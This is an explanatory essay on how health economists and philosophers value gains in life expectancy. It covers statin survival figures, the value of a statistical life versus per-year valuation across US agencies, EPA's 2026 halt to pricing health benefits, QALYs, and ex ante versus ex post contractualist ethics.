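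In such a model, a drug either prevents a fatal event or has no effect on it, so it never delays a heart attack by a few months. The share of men who gain is therefore roughly the proportion of deaths due to heart disease and stroke multiplied by the percentage by which the drug reduces them. When the researchers set these inputs at 25 and 30 percent, 7.5 percent of men gained, and when they set them at 20 and 40 percent, 7.9 percent did.

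The same average gain could be shared among more men. Cholesterol builds up in the arteries over decades, so a drug that slows the build-up might delay every fatal heart attack and stroke instead of preventing some of them. In the original model, a 30 percent reduction in these deaths helps 7 percent of men, which implies that about 23 percent would have died of these causes without the drug. If the average gain of 7 months across all men went only to that 23 percent, each would gain about 30 months. The drug may also prevent some events and delay others.

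Finegold and colleagues acknowledge that trials cannot establish how much any one person gains, "because each patient lives only once". But they present the concentration of gains in a small minority as a result of their study, when it is closer to an assumption. Trials of the drug support the 7 months if its effect lasts for life, but they do not justify telling a man of 50 that he has a 93 percent chance of gaining nothing.

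Whether a treatment gives everyone a small gain or a few people a large one could change what patients decide. Researchers asked 396 people in three British cities to choose between one extra year of healthy life for certain and a chance of ten extra years. A third of those offered a 2 percent chance preferred it, although its average gain is only a fifth as large. Whether a society should care how a gain is spread is a separate, moral question.

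### Three or four days

Kristensen, Christensen and Hallas (2015) reported a much smaller figure for statins in *The effect of statins on average survival in randomised trials*. They measured the area between the survival curves of treated and untreated patients in 11 trials lasting between two and about six years. Statins postponed death by a median of 3.2 days across the trials of people without heart disease and 4.1 days across the trials of people who already had it. Results in individual trials ranged from a loss of 10 days to a gain of 27.

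The three-day and 7-month figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. The review counted only the days gained before each trial ended. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients die each year and the drug lowers that rate by a tenth. After five years, about one more patient in 200 is alive in the treated group. These extra survivors have gained an average of two and a half years each by then, or between four and five days per person in the treated group. If they live another ten years on average after the trial stops, the gain rises by about 18 days per person, even if nobody takes another pill. Patients who keep taking the drug for decades stand to gain much more, as long as it continues to work.

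Reading the result as "statins add three days to your life" is also wrong because patients did not all gain the same amount of time. In the example, about 95 percent of patients would have survived the trial without the drug, so they could not have gained any time during it. The average gain of four or five days comes entirely from the remaining 5 percent. If the drug postponed all of their deaths, they gained an average of about three months each within the trial. If it postponed as few deaths as the data allow, one patient in 200 gained two and a half years.

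The missing information matters less for putting a price on a policy. Hammitt and colleagues show that when nobody can tell beforehand who will have the larger reductions in risk, an economist needs only the average reduction across the population. If a test could identify those people, the policy's value might depend on how the reductions were distributed.

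## What a saved life or a gained year is worth

Economists usually value a reduction in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $117 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $11.7 million, and we would expect one fewer death among them, so the VSL is $11.7 million. Because the VSL is itself an average, economists can use it to value a policy from the average reduction in risk.

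The VSL of $11.7 million is the rate at which people in the group trade money for small reductions in risk, not a sum any of them has offered to pay. The rate does not hold for large risks. A person who pays $117 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would need $5.85 million to remove a risk of one in two at the same rate. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers to common questions, states that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. In 2010 the agency proposed renaming the VSL the value of mortality risk reduction and quoting it per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, so $11.7 million would become $11.70.

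Most estimates of what a saved life is worth come from wages. If a dangerous job pays $1,170 a year more than a similar safe one, and one more worker in 10,000 dies in it each year, the workers are trading risk for money at $11.7 million per expected death. This assumes they know the risk and could have taken the safer job. Other estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a safer product or a lower risk of illness.

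The Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life comes from 26 studies published between 1974 and 1991, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. Their estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) says that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error, and that people's incomes and attitudes to risk may have changed since.

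### The American figures in 2026

The United States has no single official VSL. The Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the $11.7 million that a January 2026 newsletter in the Archive of Political Emails gave as the agency's value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets the Department of Health and Human Services' value at $14.1 million for risks reduced in 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million.

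Part of the difference comes from how the agencies adjust for income growth. The health and transport departments raise their figures for both inflation and growth in Americans' incomes, and each figure has grown by about 55 percent since the early 2010s. The environmental agency adjusts its base figure only for inflation and accounts for income growth separately when it values benefits in future years.

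The health department also publishes a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, so an analyst can more than triple a policy's estimated value by using the high figure instead of the low one.

### From a life to a year

The usual way to price a year of life is to divide the VSL by the remaining life expectancy of the people it came from. They are about 40 years old on average and have about 40 years left, so $11.7 million becomes

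$11,700,000 ÷ 40 = $292,500 per year.

The value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) rests on two assumptions, which the environmental agency's guidance states. The first is that people who pay to reduce their risk of dying are paying only for the years they would otherwise lose. The second is that each of those years is worth the same, whether the person is 45 or 85.

The health department follows the same steps but discounts the future years. A 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left on average. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those years count as 23.1, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives a value of about $611,000 for each year. At 7 percent they count as 13.7, which gives $1,030,000. A higher discount rate raises the value of each year because the same $14.1 million is divided by fewer years.

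### Two prices for one day

The one-day gain for 60 million people comes to about 164,000 life-years, worth about $48 billion at $292,500 per life-year. The same gain counted as 13,700 deaths postponed by 12 years each is worth about $160 billion at $11.7 million per death.

Both totals cover the 80 years it takes for the gain to build up, without discounting, and use the same death rates and VSL. They differ only in the number of years over which they spread the VSL. The life-year method divides $11.7 million by 40 years to get $292,500 a year, so it values postponing a death by 12 years at about $3.5 million. The other method counts the full $11.7 million for those 12 years. The ratio between the totals is therefore 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3, whatever the VSL.

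Discounting the years narrows the gap. On the health department's figures, a death postponed by 12 years gains about ten discounted years, worth roughly $6.1 million, which is 43 percent of a VSL instead of 30 percent. The example is then worth about $83 billion by years and $193 billion by deaths. An analyst who multiplies the department's $611,000 per discounted year by undiscounted years gets $100 billion, which wrongly mixes discounted and undiscounted figures.

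The annual cost per person is easier to judge. The rule postpones about 171 deaths a year, which lowers the average person's risk by about 1 in 350,000. If people pay $117 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000, this one is worth $33 a year to each of them. If the benefit is valued in life-years instead, it is worth $10. A rule that costs each person $20 a year would therefore be worth its cost only under the first valuation.

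But most of that reduction goes to old people, so choosing between $33 and $10 means deciding what a given reduction in risk is worth to an old person compared with a 40-year-old. The table uses remaining life expectancy from the 2024 American life table.

| Age | Years left | Payment for a 1 in 100,000 cut, if all lives count the same | Payment for the same cut, if all years count the same | Value of each year, if all lives count the same |
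|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | $117 | $175 | $196,000 |
| 40 | 41.0 | $117 | $120 | $285,000 |
| 65 | 19.7 | $117 | $58 | $594,000 |
| 80 | 9.4 | $117 | $27 | $1.24 million |
| 90 | 4.6 | $117 | $13 | $2.54 million |

If the same value of a statistical life (VSL) applies at every age, a year of life is worth 13 times as much for a 90-year-old as for a 20-year-old. If every year of life is given the same value instead, a 90-year-old would pay only a ninth of what a 40-year-old would pay for the same reduction in the risk of death.

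### What older people will pay

Economic theory does not settle how the value of a saved life changes with age. Older people have fewer years to protect, but many also have savings and less time to spend them, so giving up money is less of a sacrifice for them. According to the environmental agency's guidance, models of lifetime spending need strong assumptions even to determine whether the value rises or falls with age.

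Evidence from wages is mixed on how the value of a saved life changes with age. A 2003 review by Viscusi and Aldy covered more than 60 studies from ten countries. Eight of the wage studies examined age, and five of those found that older workers received significantly less extra pay for risk. Several later studies found that the value rises until about the average age and then falls, while others found no relationship or a steady rise. Wage studies also provide little evidence about the ages that matter most here, since few people of 80 have jobs.

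Surveys can reach retired people. A 2002 survey by Krupnick and colleagues found that willingness to pay changed significantly only after age 70. A 2004 survey by Alberini and colleagues found no difference among younger age groups and a 20 percent reduction from age 70 onwards, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

If all years counted the same, the reduction after 70 would be more than half, because people of that age have less than half the remaining years of a 40-year-old. A 20 percent reduction is much closer to valuing all lives equally. Applied to every death after 65, or 84 percent of deaths in the American life table, it would lower the $160 billion only to about $133 billion. That favours the higher of the two prices, but only slightly, because the evidence is a few surveys with wide margins of error, and the true decline could be steeper.

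Health raises the same difficulty as age. Particle pollution seems to do most harm to people who are already ill, so a value estimated from healthy workers may not apply to them. The agency cites one study in which people in worse health were willing to pay less for a longer life, and another that found no significant effect of health on what people would pay.

The agency used a value per life-year as an alternative case in its reviews of the Clean Air Act in the 1990s. It now tells analysts to use the same VSL for everyone, rather than a value per life-year or a VSL that varies with age, and to report the ages of the people affected where they can.

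### The senior discount

The agency had tried a lower value for older people. A study it published in 2002 applied age-specific values to deaths from air pollution, using adjustments that Jones-Lee and colleagues had measured in 1985. In 2003 it used a lower value for people over 65 in its analysis of Clear Skies, a Bush administration proposal to cut power plant emissions. The economists Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi, quoted in the Federal Register (2026), recall an outcry over this "senior discount" and write that government agencies have since avoided devaluing older people's lives.

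The dispute mattered for clean-air policy because a discount for people over 65 lowers the value of almost all the benefits of a rule on fine particles. Critics also object on principle, and the agency's current guidance notes a concern that adjusting for age implies support for unequal protection from environmental risks.

From 2004 to 2008 the agency's air office used a lower VSL for people of every age, $6.6 million instead of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The lower figure never went through scientific peer review, and the agency went back to the older one.

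An attempt to set a higher value for children has also failed. In April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that doubled the VSL for anyone under 18, to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, saying that the evidence came from four surveys, none about product safety and some of unrepresentative groups, such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. It also objected that the value of a person's safety would halve on their eighteenth birthday, that courts might strike down rules based on the higher figure, and that it would appear to be inflating benefits to justify regulation.

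Counting remaining years of life would give a similar result to the doubling, at least for the youngest. A newborn has 79.0 years ahead and a 40-year-old 41.0, so at a constant price per year the newborn's VSL is 1.9 times as high. The same arithmetic supports the commission's worry that its approach might lead it to neglect older people. Any method that gives a child twice the value of a 40-year-old because of the years ahead also gives an 80-year-old about a quarter of the 40-year-old's value.

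### Benefits without a price

The environmental agency now uses neither price for its rules on fine particles and ozone. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, dates the change to 12 January 2026, when the agency released an economic analysis with a final rule on new combustion turbines, which burn gas or oil to generate power. The agency still estimates how many tonnes of pollution a rule will prevent and still puts costs to industry in dollars.

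The EPA says it stopped pricing health effects mainly because its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It also says the science supports the figures less well now that emissions have fallen so far, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). It told Axios that it will resume pricing health effects once updated models meet "rigorous" standards.

Resources for the Future published a rebuttal the same month by Bryan Hubbell and Alan Krupnick, who divide the agency's case into five arguments and answer each. Both have a stake in the debate, since Hubbell led the agency team that built its software for estimating these benefits, and Krupnick was an author of the surveys on age described above.

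Two of the agency's arguments are that it had described the uncertainty poorly and that it should not have given single central estimates. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had published confidence ranges for decades, usually with separate estimates from two large studies, and had revised its methods after repeated expert reviews. The agency's guidelines call for a central estimate together with a range. Hubbell and Krupnick also point out that the turbine analysis discusses the uncertainty of the costs in six lines, without numbers, yet still reports the costs in dollars.

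The third argument is that the agency lacks the confidence to apply a VSL. Hubbell and Krupnick's reply to this one is weaker. They cite an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development review of 277 studies from 49 countries, and the method's endorsement by every president since Jimmy Carter. Long use and frequent review show that the method is accepted, but the number is still imprecise, and the health department's own range runs from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

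Fourth, the agency doubts that cutting pollution has benefits where the air already meets the national standard of nine micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the law requires a standard with an adequate margin of safety, which is a policy judgement, and that nobody has found a level below which particles are harmless. They accept that the size of the effect is less certain below about eight micrograms.

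The last argument is that rules aimed at other pollutants should not get credit for reducing particles. Hubbell and Krupnick respond that a sound analysis counts every effect, intended or not. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974 was meant to save fuel but also reduced road deaths. Hubbell and Krupnick would also count unintended harms, such as the extra carbon dioxide from the electricity that cement plants use to comply with a pollution rule.

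Uncertainty about the dollar value of benefits is a reason to publish a range of estimates rather than none. If the benefits are left blank and the costs are in dollars, anyone who subtracts one from the other treats the benefits as zero. Christa Hasenkopf of the University of Chicago told Vox reporter Irfan that unless both are in dollars, "you're not able to compare the cost to the benefits."

The Clean Air Act forbids the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh costs against benefits when it sets air-quality standards, so the dollar value of saved lives never determined those standards, though it did help justify them to the public. When the EPA tightened the fine-particle standard in 2024, it projected up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. That is about $10 million per death prevented, so nearly all of the $46 billion comes from the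 value of a statistical life (VSL).

The same announcement claimed as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar of cost. Using the life-year price, at 12 years per death, would lower that to about $23. The benefits would still far exceed the costs, so the choice between the two prices matters little for a rule like this one.

The choice between the two prices matters more for the rules the agency has since repealed. In September 2026 it withdrew its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, and in November Resources for the Future put the resulting health losses at more than double the agency's estimate of the savings. Most of those losses are presumably deaths. If the ratio is only slightly above two, the life-year price would bring it down to about 0.6, and the repeal would appear worthwhile when only health losses are weighed against the savings. When the institute includes climate damage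 and the repeal of vehicle standards, it finds losses of over $3.4 trillion, more than five times the savings. Those losses would exceed the savings at either price.

The agency has also extended its new practice to its repeal of mercury limits for power plants. According to the National Law Review, the analysis for that repeal gave a dollar figure for the cost savings but not for the health benefits. Whether the agency may lawfully leave such benefits out is now a central question in the litigation. The law on mercury requires the agency to consider cost, but the duty to analyze benefits fully comes mainly from executive branch instructions, which a president can change.

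### Equal lives, equal years and fair innings

Surveys of what people will pay cannot settle whether to use a single value of a statistical life (VSL) or a single value per year of life, because each reflects a view about fairness. A single VSL treats every postponed death alike, while a single value per year favours people with more years to gain.

Using the same VSL for everyone is a moral choice. Richer people will pay more for safety, so a VSL based strictly on what each person would pay would make clean air worth more in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. The environmental agency's scientific advisers support raising the VSL as the country grows richer, but not varying it between rich and poor people alive at the same time. An agency that ignores differences in income because it regards people as equals can ignore differences in age for the same reason.

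The case for counting lives equally is that each person has one life and, at death, loses all that remains of it, whether that is five years or fifty. But any count of lives saved, taken literally, gives an extra month for a dying 90-year-old the same weight as seven more decades for a child, and few people accept that.

Counting years avoids this result and can also be defended on grounds of prudence. Almost everyone hopes to live through every stage of life, so a person who did not know their own age would want resources to go where they add the most years. But the rule also favours people who are expected to live longer for any reason. If poor people die earlier, saving a poor person of 50 gains fewer years than saving a rich person of the same age. The rule would then give the poor person lower priority because of an existing injustice, which adds another.

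A third view, called "fair innings" after a batsman's turn in cricket, holds that everyone is owed a reasonable span of life, often put at around 70 years, and that people who have not yet had it should come first. Healthcare Economist's *An empirical test for the Fair Innings hypothesis* (2025) isolates this view with an imaginary case. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old will each die at once without a pill that gives ten more years of life, and there is only one pill. Either choice saves one life and adds ten years, so counting lives and counting years both give a tie. On the fair innings view, the pill goes to the 20-year-old, because the 70-year-old has already had a reasonable span of life.

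The three views come apart in other cases too:

| Choice | Equal lives | Most years | Fair innings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years for a 20-year-old, or ten for a 70-year-old | Either | Either | The 20-year-old |
| Five years for a 30-year-old, or eight for a 75-year-old | Either | The 75-year-old | The 30-year-old |
| Thirty years for one person of 55, or ten each for two people of 75 | The two | The 55-year-old | The 55-year-old |

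One problem with the fair innings view is that a fixed threshold can treat people aged 69 and 71 very differently, though they are only two years apart. Another is that women live longer than men on average, so giving priority to people with shorter expected lifespans would favour men. A less rigid version drops the threshold and gives each added year more weight the fewer years a person has had. In *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, Ottersen, Mæstad and Norheim (2014) try to quantify the trade-off between a principle of this kind, which favours people with the least health over their whole lives, and the principle of producing the greatest benefit.

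Neither price in the example accounts for fair innings. An analyst could include it by multiplying the value of each life-year by a weight that falls with age, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Quality-adjusted years

Unlike all the views so far, health economists usually give a year in pain less weight than a year in good health. They calculate quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) by multiplying the years a person spends in a state of health by a score for that state, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a score of 0.7 make seven QALYs. A treatment that raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years gains two QALYs, although nobody lives longer.

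The health department values QALYs in the same way as life-years. It estimates that a 40-year-old American has 40.7 years left, or 33.6 QALYs, which is an average quality score of about 0.83. With both discounted at 3 percent, a QALY is worth $726,000 and a life-year $611,000.

People who are asked directly give much lower figures. *Comparing WTP values of different types of QALY gain*, where WTP stands for willingness to pay, reports a survey of 17,657 people in nine European countries. On average, they would pay about $11,000, adjusted for purchasing power, for one QALY gained through better health. The American figure is 66 times as high. Some of the difference may come from incomes, and some from the European question being about better health while the American figure is based on the risk of death. But much of it probably comes from scaling. The American calculation multiplies a payment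 of a hundred dollars or so by 100,000, whereas the European survey asks about a large gain, for which people cannot pay more than their household can afford.

A health service can use QALYs to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. It cannot do this with life-years alone, because the hip replacement may add no years. Critics object that QALYs make some people's lives worth less to save. Suppose two people need the same emergency operation and would each live ten more years. One is in full health and gains ten QALYs. The other has a permanent disability with a score of 0.7 and gains seven. If only one operation is possible, maximizing QALYs means treating the first patient. The second is passed over because of a disability that is unrelated to the operation and does not make them any less keen to live.

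Setting the disabled patient's score to 1 would remove the discrimination, but then a treatment that cured the disability would count as no gain, and the service would have no reason to pay for it. An analyst can avoid both problems by counting every year of life as a full year when a treatment saves lives and using the lower scores when it improves health, but the total is then no longer a single consistent measure. Counting life-years instead avoids the discrimination but ignores pain and illness.

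Many members of the public seem uneasy about ranking patients by disability. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a British survey about who should get intensive care in a pandemic, found that about 40 percent of respondents preferred to toss a coin when patients differed in the type or degree of their disability. In an earlier survey about newborns, the share was about 20 percent. The researchers suggest that people may doubt whether anyone can judge another person's quality of life, or may want to avoid discrimination.

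Health services often give every QALY the same value, although people's stated preferences suggest that the value may vary with the patient's age (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026, *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*).

### Two and a half lives for one

*Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on whether people would rather save more lives or more years of life. The researchers ran it during the COVID-19 pandemic with more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Brazil, China, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also describe the results in *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, an article on the website of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

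Respondents imagined a life-saving vaccine that could go to only one group. They chose between one person of 55, with about 30 years left, and one or more people of 75, with about ten years left each. The researchers varied the number of older people and found the number at which respondents switched.

Respondents chose between saving one 55-year-old and saving one or more 75-year-olds. Someone who counts lives equally would switch to saving the older group once it had two people, and someone who counts years of life would switch at three. About two thirds of respondents chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, they treated one 55-year-old as equal to about two and a half 75-year-olds, and the figure was below three in most of the countries.

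The average lies closer to counting years than to counting lives, but the typical person may not hold a view in between. Someone who believes in fair innings might value one younger life as much as four or five older ones, and someone who believes in equal lives might value it as much as only one. A mix of such people could average two and a half even if none of them agreed with that figure. People can also easily endorse conflicting principles. At public meetings in Maryland between 2012 and 2014, participants wanted pandemic planners to save the most lives and also the most life-years.

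The result also differs from the evidence on what people would pay. An exchange rate of two and a half values a 75-year-old's life at 40 percent of a 55-year-old's, whereas people over 70 in the 2004 survey would pay only about 20 percent less than others for their own safety. The 2004 survey covered what people would spend on themselves, while the other covered whom a society should save when it cannot save everybody. The VSL measures only the first, yet governments use it for decisions that resemble the second.

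The exchange rate also depended on employment, which neither lives nor years capture. In some versions the researchers told respondents whether each person had a job. When only the 55-year-old was working, respondents would give up more than three older lives for the younger one. When only the 75-year-old was working, many preferred to save the older person. When both had the same employment status, the rate was just over two older lives for one younger life, about midway between valuing lives equally and valuing years equally.

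## Whether equal expected gains are equally good

Suppose a government can offer a million people, all aged 40, one of two programmes. The first gives each person 8.8 more hours of life for certain. The second gives each person a 1 in 40,000 chance of 40 more years. Both add about 1,000 life-years in total, but under the second, about 25 people gain 40 years each and everyone else gains nothing.

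Each person's expected gain is the same under both programmes, because 40 years divided by 40,000 is 8.8 hours. The monetary value is also the same. At $11.7 million per statistical life, a 1 in 40,000 cut in the risk of dying is worth $292.50, and so are 8.8 hours at $292,500 per life-year. An analyst who counts expected life-years, or their value in money, therefore has no reason to prefer either programme, but many people do prefer one, both for themselves and as government policy.

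### One person's choice

Economists describe a person's attitude to lifespan with a function u(t), which measures how good it would be for that person to live t more years. The expected utility of longevity is the average of u(t) over all possible lifespans, weighted by how likely each one is:

V = ∫ f(t) u(t) dt,

where f(t) is the probability density of dying t years from now. If every extra year is worth the same to someone, u is a straight line and only life expectancy matters. That person is risk-neutral about lifespan and does not mind which programme they get. For a risk-averse person, each further year adds less than the one before, so they would give up some life expectancy to be less uncertain about when they will die. For a risk-seeking person, each further year adds more, and the uncertainty is attractive.

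Whether a risk-averse person will choose the certain 8.8 hours depends on when the 40 years would come. For a 40-year-old who will otherwise die at 80, the programme might offer a 1 in 40,000 chance of living to 120, or it might remove a 1 in 40,000 risk of dying today. Both are a 1 in 40,000 chance of 40 more years. The table shows how many certain hours, added at age 80, each would be worth to people with different attitudes.

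| Attitude to lifespan | Utility of t more years | A chance of living to 120 | Removing the risk of dying today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | t | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Risk-averse | √t | 7.3 hours | 17.5 hours |
| Risk-seeking | t^1.5 | 10.7 hours | 5.8 hours |

The risk-averse person would rather have a certain gain of 8.8 hours than a small chance of extreme old age. But removing the risk of dying today is worth twice as much to them as the certain gain, because it protects the years between 40 and 80, while 8.8 hours added at the end of life don't make an early death less likely. Anyone who discounts their own future years at a constant rate is risk-averse in this sense, because they give the least weight to the last years of a long life.

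Attitudes to risk can change which treatment is best. In a 1978 study by McNeil and colleagues, 12 of 14 lung cancer patients were risk-averse about lifespans of up to 25 years. Surgery offered a longer life expectancy than radiation and better odds of surviving five years, but some patients die during the operation or soon after. Given their preferences, radiation was the better choice for many of the 14.

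### A month of life in three patterns

*Preferences for Life-Expectancy Gains* (Hammitt and Tunçel, 2015) asked French adults aged 20 to 69 to choose between three ways of gaining the same 30 to 37 days of life expectancy. The first lowered their risk of dying for the next ten years only. The second subtracted the same amount from their risk in every future decade. The third cut their risk by 0.73 percent in every decade, so most of the reduction came in old age, when the risk is highest.

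The ten-year programme makes lifespan less uncertain because it prevents early deaths, while the percentage cut makes it more uncertain because it mostly lengthens lives that are already long. A risk-averse person should therefore rank the ten-year programme first and the percentage cut last, a risk-seeking person should do the reverse, and a risk-neutral person should be indifferent.

Of the 1,024 people who answered all three questions, 85 percent gave consistent rankings, meaning that if they preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C. Random answers would have been consistent only 48 percent of the time. The rankings of 23 percent were risk-neutral, 16 percent risk-seeking and 14 percent risk-averse. Another 31 percent gave consistent rankings of the programmes that no single attitude to risk explains.

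As a check, Hammitt and Tunçel offered a delayed version of one programme that gave the same gain in life expectancy, but with no benefit for 10 or 20 years and a larger one afterwards. The delayed version was chosen by 81 percent of risk-seeking people and refused by 77 percent of risk-averse people.

Two other surveys used the same three patterns. In *How would you like your gain in life expectancy to be provided?* (2010), Nielsen, Chilton and colleagues interviewed 129 people aged around 40 in Newcastle, England, about a six-month gain. In *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy* (2023), Hammitt and Tunçel surveyed about 1,000 Americans on gains of 7 to 28 days.

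| Survey | Gain | Consistent rankings | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 129 people | 6 months | about 90% | 6% | 23% | 22% |
| France, 1,024 people | about 1 month | 85% | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| United States, about 1,000 people | 7 to 28 days | 88% | 13% | 20% | 12% |

In Wright and Weinstein's collection of estimates, only quitting smoking and a substantial exercise programme added as much as six months to the general population's life expectancy, so the British question was less realistic. But the British respondents probably answered more carefully, because the researchers met them in small groups and first had them play a gambling game to get used to survival curves.

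The French survey probably overstates how many people are risk-neutral. Respondents who said they were indifferent took a median of about 8 minutes to finish it, compared with 14 minutes for all respondents. They had fewer questions to answer, but Hammitt and Tunçel thought the difference was large enough to suggest that many had rushed.

Other answers also look careless. In follow-up questions, the researchers shrank the gain from each person's preferred programme to find when they would switch to the other. Of the 448 people who preferred the equal subtraction to the ten-year programme, 15 percent still chose it when it added no life.

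Preferences also depend on the gamble offered. Delprat and colleagues asked more than 1,400 Americans aged 40 to 60 whether they would rather live to 80 for certain or have an even chance of dying at 70 or 90. Thirty-eight percent were risk-averse and 35 percent risk-seeking. When the gamble was between dying at 65 and 95, 59 percent were risk-averse and only 19 percent risk-seeking. But in a study of 200 cancer patients by Reed and colleagues, 51 percent preferred a gamble, with a one in ten chance of surviving ten years and 1.1 years otherwise, to two years for certain.

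Adding up life-years treats everyone as risk-neutral, which fits less than a quarter of the people in any of the three surveys. It is hard to say how to correct for this, because the risk-averse and the risk-seeking are about equally common and would want opposite corrections. In the American survey, the amounts people said they would pay rose with the size of the gain and averaged about $500,000 per life-year, but the differences between risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking people were too imprecise to be much use. For small gains, treating equal expected gains as equally good is a reasonable compromise between people with different attitudes to risk in their own lives.

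### Claims before and after the outcome

A government choosing for a million people has to consider more than each person's attitude to risk. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, it should act in a way that it could justify to each person separately. Each person's claim is stronger the more that person stands to gain or lose, and in the theory's simplest form, the government should satisfy the strongest single claim without adding up the weaker ones. Contractualists disagree about how strong a claim is when a person has only a chance of gaining.

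On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects before the outcome is known. A 1 in 40,000 chance of 40 more years gives a claim about as strong as 8.8 certain hours, so the two programmes tie. If the odds improved to 1 in 39,000, everyone would have a slightly stronger claim to the chance than to the hours. On the ex post view, the strength of a claim depends on how people end up. If the government gives everyone the 8.8 hours, about 25 people will each miss 40 years of life. Their claims are far stronger than anyone's claim to 8.8 hours, so the government should choose the chance.

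Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). He compares vaccines for a million children who will all die of a virus if they are not vaccinated.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest claim against it, ex ante | Strongest claim against it, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% risk of dying and is otherwise unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | A death |
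| 3 | 1,000 children, known in advance, die and the rest are unharmed | A death | A death |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. On the ex post view, vaccine 1 is best, and vaccines 2 and 3 are about equally bad.

The main argument for Frick's ranking starts with one child, Ann. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, illustrates it by scoring full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann 8 for certain and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so anyone choosing for Ann alone would pick vaccine 2. The other 999,999 children face the same choice, so vaccine 2 seems right for them as well. The government can tell even the parents of a child who dies that it chose what was best for that child given everything it knew.

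Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject this reasoning with an example of two boys, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, scored at 0.8. A second would leave one boy with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine gives each boy a higher expected score, 0.825.

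But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if we knew Adam would be the lucky one, we should choose the equal medicine, because Bill's loss matters more than Adam's gain. If we knew Bill would be lucky, we should choose it for Adam's sake. They argue that since we would choose the equal medicine whatever we found out, we should choose it now.

If the 25 people who gain would otherwise die at 40, the same reasoning favours a 1 in 40,000 chance of 40 more years over 8.8 hours for everyone. Someone who would save 25 known people instead of giving everyone 8.8 hours should make the same choice without knowing who the 25 are. If the 25 would otherwise die at 80 and would live to 120, concern for the worst off favours giving everyone 8.8 hours, because the 25 would already have had long lives.

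The US Preventive Services Task Force faced a real choice of this kind in 2009. It judged that, for each woman in her forties, the expected harms of routine mammograms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against them. Screening would have left the average woman slightly worse off but greatly helped the few with undiagnosed cancer. The task force has since reversed that advice.

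### What each view gets wrong

Rüger objects to the ex ante view with the story of a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at Zeta's box, killing her, or at the other 25 boxes. Those have thicker glass, so the hostages inside would survive but be permanently disfigured, with a score of 9.5. If we cannot add up the smaller claims, we should save Zeta.

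If the boxes were opaque, nobody would know who was in the thin one. Each hostage would then have an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view would now require us to let someone be killed to spare 25 others a much smaller harm, although the only difference is that we can't see who is in which box. With fewer than 20 other hostages, it would require the opposite. The answer therefore depends on the number of people, a result contractualists wanted to avoid.

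Another objection is that even if we permit driving because everyone can expect to gain from it, we still seem to owe something to the people it injures. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why we should compensate them.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, repairs the ex ante view by basing claims on the risks people actually face, whether or not anyone can identify those people. The hostage in the thin box faces certain death, so their claim keeps its full strength. If a wheel spin were to choose the victim, nobody would face certain death beforehand, and every claim would be weak.

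Steuwer's example of a doctor makes the repair look natural. The doctor must give two unconscious patients the same treatment, knowing that it will help one and harm the other, but not which. The patients' interests seem to agree when they are identified by name, since each has even odds of being helped or harmed, but plainly conflict when they are identified by disease. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle behind the ex ante view, that we should not choose a policy when another gives everyone better prospects, is not completely defined.

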